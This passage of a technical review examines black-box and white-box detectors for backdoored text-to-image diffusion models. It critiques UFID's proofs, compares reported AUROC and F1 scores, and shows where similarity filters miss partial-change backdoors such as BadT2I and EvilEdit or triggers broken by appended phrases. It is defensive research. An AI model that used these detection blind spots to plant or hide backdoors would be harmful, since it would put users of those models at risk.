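$$\mathrm{MSCR} = \frac{\lvert\{\,z_i, z_j : S(z_i,z_j) > \kappa\,\}\rvert}{N}$$

Diff-Cleanse flags the model as backdoored if the ratio reaches 0.5. As with UFID, the printed formula is ambiguous. If the numerator counts pairs, 100 identical images give 4,950 pairs and a ratio of 49.5, so 0.5 would be a strange threshold. The name suggests that the numerator should count the images in the largest group of similar ones. On that reading, if 83 of 100 images show the same hat, the ratio is 0.83 and Diff-Cleanse flags the model.

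The limit $\kappa$ sets how similar two images must be to count as alike. It is 0.9 when the target is one fixed image. In the method's detailed instructions, it drops to 0.75 for backdoors that produce a whole class, such as horses. This makes sense because two horses are less alike than two copies of one picture, but a real defender wouldn't know which kind of target to expect. They would have to test with both limits, or always use the lower one and accept a greater risk of flagging a clean model as backdoored.

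Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Its accuracy was 97% for one group of VillanDiffusion models and 100% for every other group. Elijah, the older method they compared it with, was as accurate on many models but scored only 50% and 62% on two of the VillanDiffusion groups. Unlike Diff-Cleanse, Elijah also needs a collection of clean and backdoored models for training.

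The patterns that the search finds rarely look like the attacker's trigger, but they often work as well as it does. They produced the target in 83% to 100% of pictures for backdoors that produce a fixed image, and in 71% to 73% for backdoors that produce a class. A defender can therefore see in the pictures what the attacker planted, which is more convincing than a number above a threshold. On a CIFAR-10 model, the search took two to eight minutes with one V100 graphics card, depending on the attack. Training such a model took 18 to 51 hours.

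### How black-box is it?

Jiang and colleagues call their search "Black Box Trigger Inversion", but they assume the defender has white-box access. The search itself seems to need less access than that. To adjust the pattern, it estimates how the final pictures depend on the starting noise. It gets this estimate from the equation for how a backdoor mixes picture, noise and trigger, so it apparently doesn't have to trace the effect back through the network's weights. Only the repair stage, which removes 1% to 2% of the network's channels, clearly requires access to the weights.

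The search requires much more than entering prompts. The defender must supply the exact starting noise and choose the sampler, and may have to generate as many as 10,000 images to test one small model. Someone who has downloaded the model can do all of this, but a customer of an image service usually can't set the starting noise and would have to pay for every image.

Diff-Cleanse also doesn't cover models that take prompts. It finds a trigger by changing a noise pattern in tiny steps and checking whether each step helps, but words can't be changed in such small steps. When a defender can reach a text-to-image model only through its prompts, the similarity check still tests one request at a time.

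## Why triggered images were expected to be more alike

A similarity filter relies on the prediction that when a defender slightly changes a request, a triggered request will keep producing similar pictures while a clean one will produce varied pictures. Guan and colleagues defend this prediction with a causal argument and three mathematical results, but their tests on several attacks support it much better than the mathematics does.

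### A second route to the picture

Guan and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a clean request to a model that generates images from noise alone, the graph has one arrow, from the starting noise to the image, so changing the noise changes the image.

For a triggered request, Guan and colleagues add the attacker to the diagram, with two more arrows. One runs from the attacker to the input, because the attacker puts the trigger there. The other runs from the attacker to the picture, because the attacker trained the model to draw the target. The original arrow from input to picture becomes a grey dotted line, because they expect it to play only a minor role. They call the attack a confounder, meaning something that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

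If the defender adds a little noise to a triggered input, the trigger is still there, so the model draws the target again. Guan and colleagues extend the graph to text-to-image models by replacing the noise with the prompt.

Deleting the trigger from the prompt removes the target from the picture, so the trigger, which the attacker installed, is a cause of the target. Taken literally, the graph gets this wrong. It shows the attacker as a confounder, with an arrow to the picture that bypasses the prompt. If that were right, deleting the trigger would make no difference to the picture. The argument still works if the second route runs from trigger to target, as long as the trigger survives the defender's change and controls most of the picture.

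The second condition holds automatically for classifiers, because a classifier outputs a single label, and once a trigger has fixed that label, the rest of the photo can't change it. *BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of graph to classifiers. Its detector adds increasing amounts of noise to a photo and checks whether the label stays the same. In an image generator, a trigger can fix only part of the output. It can turn the dog into a cat while the user's words still determine the umbrella, the street and the weather, and in that case the grey dotted arrow accounts for most of the picture.

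For classifiers, Hu and colleagues expect a clean photo to keep its label under a little noise and lose it only under a moderate amount. Guan and colleagues, however, expect even a small perturbation to change a generator's clean picture significantly.

### Where the variety of clean pictures comes from

Whether a small perturbation has that effect depends on the sampler. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) compares two samplers that can use the same trained network. The older one, DDPM, adds fresh random noise during sampling, so the same starting noise leads to very different pictures. UFID's tests on noise-only models used DDPM models. With DDPM sampling, the clean pictures would vary even if the filter repeated the request unchanged.

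The newer sampler, DDIM, adds no fresh noise in its standard form, so the starting noise fixes the main features of the picture. Song and colleagues found that a picture drawn in 20 steps often looked very similar to one drawn from the same noise in 1,000 steps. When they blended two starting noises in varying proportions, the pictures changed gradually from one to the other. UFID perturbs the starting noise with a weight of only 0.01, which gives the new noise a correlation of 0.99995 with the old. With DDIM, the five pictures from a clean request would therefore probably be near-copies, and the filter would flag them.

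A text-to-image service normally draws new starting noise for every request, which gives the pictures some variety. If the service reuses the same noise, as some do when a user fixes the random seed, most of the variety has to come from the appended phrases.

### The mathematics

The three results treat pictures as samples from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. In the notation $\mathcal{N}(\mu, vI)$, $\mu$ is the average picture and $v$ is the variance, the average squared distance of each pixel value from its mean. The $I$ means that the values vary independently and by the same amount. Each picture has $N$ values, so for CIFAR-10, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, $N = 3{,}072$.

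The starting noise has a variance of 1. Adding independent noise with weight $\alpha$ raises this to

$$\rho^2 = 1 + \alpha^2$$

With UFID's weights, $\rho^2$ is 2 in the first version ($\alpha = 1$) and 1.0001 in the published one ($\alpha = 0.01$). Guan and colleagues print $1+\alpha$ instead of $1+\alpha^2$, apparently by mistake, but the difference is tiny when $\alpha = 0.01$. The proofs in the appendix still set $\rho^2$ to 2, so they describe a much stronger perturbation than the published filter applies.

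**Lemma 1.** Let $f_\theta$ be the generator, with weights $\theta$. Suppose that its clean pictures normally follow $\mathcal{N}(x_c, \sigma_c I)$, where $x_c$ is the average clean picture and $\sigma_c$ the variance. If the starting noise $x'_T$ has variance $\rho^2$, then

$$f_\theta(x'_T) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_c, \frac{\sigma_c}{\rho^2} I\right)$$

According to this formula, clean pictures vary less when the defender adds noise. This conflicts with the method based on it, which adds noise to bring out their variety.

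The lemma is doubtful. Its proof compares the real model with a hypothetical one, trained for the noisier input, that adds $\rho^2$ times as much variance at each denoising step. It then assumes that the variance of the finished pictures differs by the same factor. But that variance also depends on the starting noise. If pictures were Gaussian and the model perfect, neither DDIM nor DDPM would behave as the lemma predicts. DDIM with enough steps would just rescale the starting noise and add the average picture, so doubling the variance of the noise would double the variance of the pictures. In a long DDPM run, the starting noise has almost no effect on the finished picture, so doubling its variance would hardly change the variance of the pictures.

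**Theorem 2.** Let triggered pictures follow $\mathcal{N}(x_b, \sigma_b I)$, where $x_b$ is their average and $\sigma_b$ their variance, and assume that

$$\sigma_c \ge \sigma_b + \rho^2$$

If the defender adds the same kind of noise to both inputs, the new variances $\sigma'_c$ and $\sigma'_b$ satisfy $\sigma'_c - \sigma'_b \ge 1$.

The appendix contains several pages of algebra about diffusion, but the theorem follows from Lemma 1 in one line. The lemma divides both variances by $\rho^2$, so

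$$\sigma'_c - \sigma'_b = \frac{\sigma_c - \sigma_b}{\rho^2} \ge \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2} = 1$$

This is the assumption divided by $\rho^2$. Guan and colleagues wanted to show that clean images are more varied than triggered ones, but they assumed it at the start. Their only support for the assumption in the published proof is the remark that the clean variance "can be a much larger value".

The first version of the paper gave a better reason. A clean request to a noise-only model can produce an image of any class, while a triggered request produces a single image or class, so the triggered outputs should vary less. This is convincing for a CIFAR-10 model, which generates only ten classes. It is less convincing for a text-to-image model, because a clean prompt already narrows the subject. If a backdoor makes a prompt for a dog produce cats, there is no obvious reason why the cats should vary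 less than the dogs.

The size of the assumed gap is another problem. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 1, and a gap of $\rho^2$, which is always more than 1, is impossible. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same condition would be easy to meet. Assuming only that $\sigma_c$ is greater than $\sigma_b$ would avoid the dependence on units, but the argument would still be circular.

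**Corollary 3.** Take two clean pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two triggered ones, $x_3$ and $x_4$, all drawn after the perturbation. Let $\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert_2$ be the straight-line distance between the first two, calculated from their pixel values, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average over many draws. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2 - \lVert x_3-x_4\rVert_2\big) \ge \frac{N(\sigma_c-\sigma_b)-\sigma_b}{\sqrt{N+1}} > 0$$

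This means that two clean pictures are on average further apart than two triggered ones. However, the proof treats $\sigma$ as a standard deviation, whereas in Theorem 2 it is the variance.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let $N = 3{,}072$, $\rho^2 = 2$, $\sigma_c = 10$ and $\sigma_b = 4$, on a scale where such variances are possible. The gap of 6 between $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ satisfies the assumption. The average distance between two pictures with this many values is very close to $\sqrt{2N\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the variance.

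| | Clean | Triggered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before adding noise | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Variance after adding noise, by Lemma 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average distance before adding noise | 248 | 157 | 91 |
| Average distance after adding noise | 175 | 111 | 64 |

With the standard deviations $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, the corollary guarantees a difference of at least 46, and the actual difference is 64. With the variances 5 and 2, it would guarantee at least 166, which is false. So the corollary is sound only with standard deviations, but its proof then uses a gap of 1 between them that Theorem 2 doesn't supply. The table also shows that, if Lemma 1 is accepted, the two kinds of request were easier to tell apart before the defender added any noise.

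Even if these errors were fixed, the results would cover little of what UFID does. They apply to distances between pixel values, while the filter compares embeddings. They also cover only Gaussian noise added to a starting noise, not phrases appended to a prompt.

### How the prediction did in tests

The evidence for the similarity check is therefore experimental. For noise-only models, Guan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos. They tested three versions of TrojDiff, each triggered by a Hello Kitty image, and BadDiffusion, a 2023 attack in which a picture of glasses makes the model generate a picture of a hat.

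The text-to-image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two datasets of captioned pictures, one of faces and one of Pokémon. A tenth of each dataset was held out for testing. The held-out captions served as clean prompts, and the same captions with a trigger added served as triggered prompts. The published version also covers both variants of Rickrolling and the personalisation attacks.

| Model | Attack | What the trigger fixes | AUROC |
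|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | TrojDiff, Mickey Mouse | the whole picture | 1.00 on both sets |
| Noise only | BadDiffusion, hat | the whole picture | 1.00 on both sets |
| Noise only | TrojDiff, handwritten sevens | a class from outside the training set | 1.00 on CIFAR-10, 0.98 on CelebA |
| Noise only | TrojDiff, horses or one class of faces | a class from the training set | 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA |
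| Text-to-image | VillanDiffusion, cat | the whole picture | 0.96 on faces, 0.94 on Pokémon |
| Text-to-image | Rickrolling, hidden prompt | the prompt | about 0.90 |
| Text-to-image | Rickrolling, added attribute | one attribute | about 0.87 |
| Text-to-image | Personalisation | one object | about 0.82 |

These are good results, especially for a detector that uses so little information. On noise-only models, UFID's AUROC was within one percentage point of that of TERD, a 2024 detector that needs the model's weights, although their precision differed by up to eight points.

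Within each kind of model, the AUROC falls as the target determines less of the image. A single fixed picture is the easiest to detect, and a class such as horses is slightly harder because it allows some variety. A personalisation attack may insert the same Chow Chow every time, but the user's prompt can still affect the setting, and the AUROC drops to about 0.82.

The trend is only rough. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, both personalisation attacks preserved less of the rest of the prompt than Rickrolling's added attribute did, so personalisation would not rank last by that measure. However, the benchmark used different targets, and an attribute such as black and white changes every part of the picture, which may make the images' encodings more similar.

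VillanDiffusion also scores lower than TrojDiff with its Mickey Mouse target, although both targets are fixed pictures. This is probably because some clean captions produce pictures that are nearly as alike as the triggered ones. The text-to-image attacks have AUROCs below 1.00, so the scores of their clean and triggered requests must overlap, although Guan and colleagues describe an obvious gap for every attack.

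They also considered an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to make the triggered pictures more varied. They retrained the Mickey Mouse backdoor with some clean pictures mixed into the target set. Detection became slightly worse, but the backdoor degraded far more. The mean squared error between its output and the Mickey Mouse picture rose above 0.15, by which point the two looked completely different. An attacker who wants one exact picture therefore gains little from this method. But the error measures distance from a single picture, so any variety counts as failure. An attacker who wants a cat wherever the user asked for a dog doesn't need an exact picture, and the user's prompts will vary the rest of the scene.

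Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID weakens when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones. They say that the BadT2I attack produces such variety, and concede in their appendix that the filter fails against it. Li and colleagues later found that the similarity assumption often fails when a backdoor changes only part of the picture. For attacks of this kind, Guan and colleagues propose giving UFID "supplementary correspondence information", presumably a measure of how well the image matches the prompt.

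## Backdoors that change only part of the picture

Suppose a model contains BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, and a user's prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella contains the trigger. All five pictures that UFID compares show a cat in an umbrella. The appended phrases still have their usual effects, and the starting noise still determines the pose, light and background. Without the trigger, the pictures would have shown a dog in an umbrella and varied in the same ways. The backdoor replaces one shared feature with another, so the pictures' average similarity hardly changes. UFID doesn't compare the pictures with the prompt, so it can't detect that the cat is wrong.

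### Similarity with and without the trigger

Li and colleagues measured the effect by averaging UFID's similarity scores over clean and triggered requests to models with different backdoors.

| Backdoor | Clean | Triggered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.8167 | 0.9446 | 0.1279 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.7989 | 0.9308 | 0.1319 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.7484 | 0.7569 | 0.0085 |
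| BadT2I, patch | 0.7484 | 0.7667 | 0.0183 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.7484 | 0.7643 | 0.0159 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 0.7989 | 0.8063 | 0.0074 |

If a defender sets a single threshold of 0.87 for all these models, roughly halfway between the highest clean average (0.8167) and the hidden-prompt average (0.9308), the filter blocks the average triggered request for VillanDiffusion and for Rickrolling's hidden prompt. The average triggered requests for all three BadT2I backdoors and the black-and-white version of Rickrolling pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.755 would catch all six, but would also block the average clean request to the VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling models, because their clean averages are higher than any of the triggered BadT2I averages.

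UFID avoids part of this problem by setting a separate threshold for each model. For the BadT2I model, a threshold of 0.752 would lie between the clean average and the dog-to-cat average. But individual requests scatter around these averages. If clean and triggered scores both follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their averages differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

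where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take $\sigma = 0.05$, an invented value. VillanDiffusion's difference then gives an AUROC of 0.96, the patch gives 0.60, and the dog-to-cat swap gives 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. For the swap to reach 0.90, $\sigma$ would have to be below 0.005.

Generating more images per prompt wouldn't solve this. It would measure their similarity more precisely, but clean prompts also vary in how similar their images are, because some leave more of the image to be determined by random noise. If that variation is much larger than the trigger's effect, the extra precision doesn't help. A defender could avoid this problem by testing the same prompt with and without the trigger, but would need to know the trigger.

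The patch result may seem surprising, because every triggered picture contains the same small image of a tower. A rough calculation shows why this matters so little. If similarity were simply an average over the picture's area, with the patch (a sixteenth of the picture) matching perfectly and the rest matching as well as clean pictures do, the score would be

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.7484 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 1 = 0.764$$

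The measured figure is 0.767. CLIP doesn't average over area in this way, so the close match is partly luck, but it illustrates how little a small patch can add to a score for the whole image.

Style backdoors, such as those that turn pictures black and white, change every pixel, but they increased the similarity between the pictures' embeddings by only 0.016 for BadT2I and 0.007 for Rickrolling. The embeddings apparently depend much more on what a picture shows than on its colours.

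### How much of the prompt survives

Whether a similarity filter can catch a backdoor depends less on what the attacker inserts than on how much of the prompt the model still follows. Two of the backdoors in the table, BadT2I and the hidden-prompt form of Rickrolling, turned a dog into a cat, and Li and colleagues class both as object replacement. Yet the trigger raised similarity by 0.13 with Rickrolling and by less than 0.01 with BadT2I. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, Rickrolling's hidden prompt discarded almost everything else in the user's request, while BadT2I kept most of it.

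Xu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025), draw a related distinction between universal backdoors, which take over the whole picture, and class-specific ones, which change a single kind of object. They compared the attention maps of triggered prompts. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the maps for all the words looked alike. With EvilEdit and personalisation, they looked much like a clean prompt's maps, except that the trigger words pointed to the attacker's object. When EvilEdit turned a cat into a zebra, the zebra was still walking among people, as the prompt specified.

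Backdoors that add a patch or change the style don't fit clearly into either class. BadT2I's patch can appear in a picture of anything, so it isn't tied to one kind of object, but it leaves most of the picture unchanged, and UFID usually can't distinguish the backdoored pictures from clean ones. How much of the prompt still appears in the picture is a better guide to whether UFID will detect a backdoor than the range of prompts on which the trigger works.

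*NaviDet* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the NaviT2I paper, adds evidence from inside the network. Zhai and colleagues blanked out single words in 500 prompts and recorded, at every denoising step, the change in neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level. Blanking out an ordinary word changed coverage very little in triggered prompts for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but it still had an effect in those for BadT2I and EvilEdit. UFID's test is similar, but it adds words instead of removing them and examines pictures instead of neurons. It can work only when the rest of the prompt no longer matters, a condition that Zhai and colleagues call "Trigger Dominance".

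### Other teams' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main results from Guan and colleagues don't include BadT2I or EvilEdit, but two other teams tested UFID on both, using the same version of Stable Diffusion. The table gives UFID's AUROC in each study.

| Attack | Guan and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98 |
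| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.90–0.91 | 0.73 | – |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 0.87 | 0.69 | – |
| Personalisation | 0.81–0.82 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | – | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| BadT2I, zero-width space | – | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| EvilEdit | – | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Both later studies used captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. Zhai and colleagues used 1,000 captions per attack and put the trigger in half of them. For EvilEdit, they kept only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, so inactive backdoors can't explain UFID's failure on that attack.

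An AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing. With 500 requests of each kind, chance typically moves the figure by about 0.02, so this is probably a real effect. The triggered pictures were slightly more varied than the clean ones, the opposite of the pattern UFID relies on. One possible reason is that the backdoor doesn't work every time, since a batch containing both cats and zebras is more varied than a batch of cats.

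In both studies, BadT2I was easier to detect when its trigger was the sentence "I like this photo." than when it was an invisible character. The sentence appears in all five versions of a triggered request and may make the pictures look more like photographs even if the backdoor does nothing. If so, UFID is partly detecting the sentence's ordinary meaning.

Xu and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO. They trained six models for each attack, with different triggers and targets, and tested each on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. UFID's F1 score was 98.4% against VillanDiffusion, 74.1% against Rickrolling, 11.1% against personalisation and 5.9% against EvilEdit.

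UFID's low F1 score on EvilEdit mainly reflects a high threshold, although it looks far worse than chance. UFID flagged only 3% of the triggered requests, and its precision was 49%, so it must have flagged about as many clean ones. On a test set that is half triggered, a filter that flags 3% of requests at random has an F1 of about 6%, and one that flags 60% at random has an F1 of about 55%. A low F1 in one study and a moderate F1 in another can therefore both come from filters that do no better than chance.

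All of these tests come from teams with a competing detector, and in each study the team's own detector had the best average, which is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the gaps. The overall pattern is more trustworthy because the rival teams reproduced UFID's excellent results on VillanDiffusion, so they presumably ran it properly, and because Guan and colleagues concede that UFID fails against BadT2I.

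### White-box detectors on the same attacks

In September 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reported a larger comparison of UFID and four white-box detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, taken from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people had typed into an image generator.

Two of the attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA, are recent. MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that people download to teach a model a new subject or style. STEBA plants a backdoor using less computing time and memory. STEDF, a detector from the same team as STEBA, looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights and during denoising. The table gives AUROCs.

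| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID (black-box) | 0.714 | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.617 | 0.519 |
| T2IShield | 0.846 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.861 | 0.735 |
| NaviT2I | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.804 |
| STEDF | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.896 |
| NDDL | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.970 |

UFID came last against every attack, although it did better against BadT2I and EvilEdit than in the two earlier studies. The choice of clean prompts may explain some of the improvement. For EvilEdit, Zhai and colleagues took both clean and triggered prompts from captions that mentioned a cat. If the triggered prompts are all about cats and the clean ones are about anything, a detector can score a few points higher by picking up the difference in subject rather than the backdoor.

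The 0.858 in the T2IShield row is harder to reconcile with other work. Zhai and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.58 for T2IShield's two tests against EvilEdit, and *Backdoor Sentinel* reports 0.54 and 0.50. Low scores are expected because EvilEdit's trigger leaves most of the attention maps that T2IShield compares unchanged. The higher figure might be the result of retraining T2IShield's classifier on examples of the attack. A detector that reads the network's internal signals can still miss a partial change if it relies on the trigger dominating the prompt.

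GrainPS, the detector from Xu and colleagues, drops that assumption. It looks for a word that changes the meaning of one object. "Beautiful" should hardly affect what "cat" means, but in a model with an EvilEdit backdoor it can push "cat" towards "zebra". GrainPS pairs each word $w$ in the prompt with each object word $o$, and checks whether the cross-attention layers treat the pair much as they treat the object alone. Some pairs differ for innocent reasons: a motorcycle store isn't much like a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same phrases:

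$$\mathrm{SA}(w,o) = \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{attention}}(w,o) - \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{BERT}}(w,o)$$

A score below −0.29 counts against the word, and counts double if the word is next to the object. If a word gets enough such scores, GrainPS flags the prompt and names the word as the likely trigger. The threshold of −0.29 comes from 1,000 clean prompts. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GrainPS had an F1 of 88.4% against personalisation and 86.9% against EvilEdit. Its F1 against VillanDiffusion was 93.1%, slightly below that of UFID, because looking for nearly identical pictures works very well against that attack.

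### Fifty cases per attack

Li and colleagues report UFID's F1 for eight backdoors, then repeat the tests with a second set of targets. Many of UFID's scores against partial changes are in the sixties, about what a filter that flags everything would get if half the requests were triggered. Comparing UFID with that filter exactly requires working out how many cases the published rates are based on.

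The paper describes 200 prompts per attack, but the reported rates fit about 50. Many are multiples of 4%, as 25 clean and 25 triggered cases would give. Others fit an uneven split. Against EvilEdit, for example, UFID's recall of 66.67% fits 14 out of 21 triggered cases, and its false positive rate of 37.93% fits 11 out of 29 clean ones. The uneven splits may come from how Li and colleagues label cases. They use a vision-language model to check whether the target appears in the image, and count a triggered request as clean if it doesn't. This could explain a set with 21 triggered cases, but not sets with 31, 35 or 37, unless the model also detected the target in some images from clean prompts.

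The reconstructed counts also give the F1 of a filter that flags every request. The table compares that score with UFID's published F1, in per cent.

| Backdoor | First target | UFID | Flag everything | Second target | UFID | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | fixed image | 90.9 | 52.9 | another image | 73.8 | 66.7 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | dog to cat | 94.6 | 82.4 | dog to bird | 91.4 | 85.1 |
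| BadT2I, object | dog to cat | 66.7 | 66.7 | motorbike to bike | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| EvilEdit | cat to zebra | 60.9 | 59.2 | dog to cat | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Personalisation | dog to cat | 63.0 | 63.0 | backpack to clock | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| BadT2I, patch | tower | 68.9 | 66.7 | mark | 51.0 | 66.7 |
| Rickrolling, style | black and white | 62.5 | 76.5 | pixel art | 26.1 | 66.7 |
| BadT2I, style | black and white | 71.0 | 66.7 | oil painting | 23.5 | 48.5 |

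Against backdoors that change only part of the picture, UFID scores at most about four points higher than a filter that flags everything, and with the second set of targets it always scores lower. It scored 79.5% against EvilEdit, but about 35 of the 50 cases were triggered, so flagging everything would have scored 82.4%.

Chance can also strongly affect results from such small sets. UFID caught 22 of the 25 requests (88%) that triggered BadT2I's black-and-white style, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 96%. Against the dog-to-cat swap, it flagged 19 of 25 triggered requests and 13 of 25 clean ones. A filter that flagged the same number of requests at random would produce a gap at least this large in about one test in seven.

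Pooling the six partial-change backdoors gives a steadier estimate. With the first targets, UFID flagged 75% of triggered requests and 54% of clean ones, which suggests a weak ability to tell them apart. With the second targets, it flagged 60% and 57%, which suggests almost no ability. This difference suggests that the choice of target affects detection a good deal, and that testing only one target per attack can mislead.

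Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Against Rickrolling's hidden prompt, a precision of 79.55% and a recall of 100% give an F1 of 88.6%, but the paper prints 94.59%. Against EvilEdit, the recall, F1 and false positive rate imply a precision of 56%, not the printed 64%. These look like copying errors, and neither changes the overall result.

A bigger concern is that the detectors were apparently not compared under the same conditions. For Rickrolling's hidden prompt, UFID's rates fit a test set of 35 triggered and 15 clean cases, while BlackMirror's fit 25 of each. The scores for GrainPS match those in Xu and colleagues' paper almost exactly, so they probably come from that paper's experiments on an older version of Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues' figures are good evidence that UFID struggles with partial changes, and larger studies confirm this, but differences of a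 few points between detectors mean very little.

### Why Rickrolling's scores vary so much

Guan and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.90 for UFID against Rickrolling's hidden prompt, which is high enough for a useful filter. In the September 2026 study, UFID performed poorly against Rickrolling, with an AUROC of 0.617.

The form of the attack could be part of the reason. The September study identifies Rickrolling only by its trigger, the Cyrillic "o", which can either invoke a hidden prompt or add an attribute, so the trigger doesn't show which form was tested. In the two papers that give AUROCs for both forms, the attribute form scored only three or four points lower, although Li and colleagues' similarity scores suggest it should be much harder to catch.

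The model version can't explain the whole difference either. Guan and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both tested the hidden prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but got AUROCs of about 0.90 and 0.73. Guan and colleagues tested on captions for faces and Pokémon, in the same style as the captions used to train their models, while Zhai and colleagues used captions for everyday photos. The DiffusionDB prompts in the September study are often long lists of details and artistic styles. When a prompt is long, the noise determines less of the picture and one appended phrase changes the prompt less, so clean pictures should be more alike and harder to distinguish from triggered ones.

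The hidden prompt also affects how uniform the pictures are. A prompt for a drawing of a bird with blue eyes will produce more uniform pictures than a prompt for just a bird. No study has varied the user's prompts and the hidden prompt separately, so it isn't known which has the larger effect.

The teams may also have calculated AUROC differently. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, every detector's AUROC is within about two points of its accuracy, which is unusual. Zhai and colleagues, for example, found an AUROC of 0.73 and an accuracy of 57.5% for UFID against the hidden prompt. The two measures coincide when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores, which normally makes it too low. UFID's accuracy against Rickrolling in the September study was 62%. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spread,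 that accuracy implies an AUROC of at least 0.67, which is close to what Zhai and colleagues found.

The choice of model matters more when newer designs are included. In the September study, UFID's AUROC against Rickrolling fell from 0.617 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.565 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.401 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhai and colleagues' chance-level result on 3.5 was 0.483 for the hidden prompt, and the result for the added attribute was only slightly better, at 0.545. Replacing the whole prompt should be one of the easiest changes for a similarity filter to detect, so a defender with a newer model shouldn't count on the 0.90 AUROC that Guan and colleagues measured on an older one.

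## Triggers that the test itself may switch off

UFID's comparison depends on the trigger still working in copies of the prompt with an extra phrase added. If the phrase disables the trigger, the copies become clean prompts and their images vary, even if the backdoor returns the same image whenever it is triggered.

Triggers made of odd characters or rare words usually still work after UFID adds its extra phrase to the prompt, because the phrase leaves them intact. In tests by Guan and colleagues, VillanDiffusion's trigger came at the end of the prompt, so UFID's phrase pushed it into the middle, but UFID still detected the attack well.

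A trigger can also be a sentence's grammatical structure or its meaning. If the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, adding "Kitchen Dish Washer" changes both the sentence and the scene it describes. The backdoor may therefore work for only some copies of the prompt, depending on which words were added.

### Counting the pairs that remain alike

If a fixed-image backdoor works in $k$ of the five images, $k(k-1)/2$ of the ten pairs consist of two target pictures. The table reuses the invented figures from the earlier example: a similarity of 0.96 between two target pictures, 0.57 between two ordinary pictures, and a threshold of 0.65. It also uses an assumed similarity of 0.45 between a target picture and an ordinary one, since the attacker's cat has little in common with a boat on a lake.

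| Images showing the target | Pairs of target pictures | Pairs of ordinary pictures | Mixed pairs | Mean similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | flagged |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.76 | flagged |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.62 | passes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.54 | passes |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.52 | passes |
| 0 (clean request) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 | passes |

If the backdoor works only for the user's own prompt, no two pictures match, and the filter returns the attacker's picture to the user. The similarity score is lower than for a clean request because four of the ten pairs compare the attacker's picture with an unrelated one.

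In this example, the filter catches the request only if the trigger survives in at least three of the four copies. If each copy keeps the trigger with probability $p$, independently of the others, the filter catches the request with probability $p^3(4-3p)$, which is 95% when $p$ is 0.9, 82% when it is 0.8 and 31% when it is 0.5. Making more copies helps only if $p$ is above about 0.6. Below that, the expected score is under the threshold, so extra copies make a miss more likely.

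Averaging is part of the problem. When three of the five pictures show the target, three pairs have a similarity of 0.96, while no pair from the clean request in the earlier example exceeded 0.66. A filter could look for the largest group of near-identical pictures instead, as Diff-Cleanse appears to do when it checks a whole model. But that wouldn't help if the trigger failed in all four copies.

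### Altering prompts to break triggers

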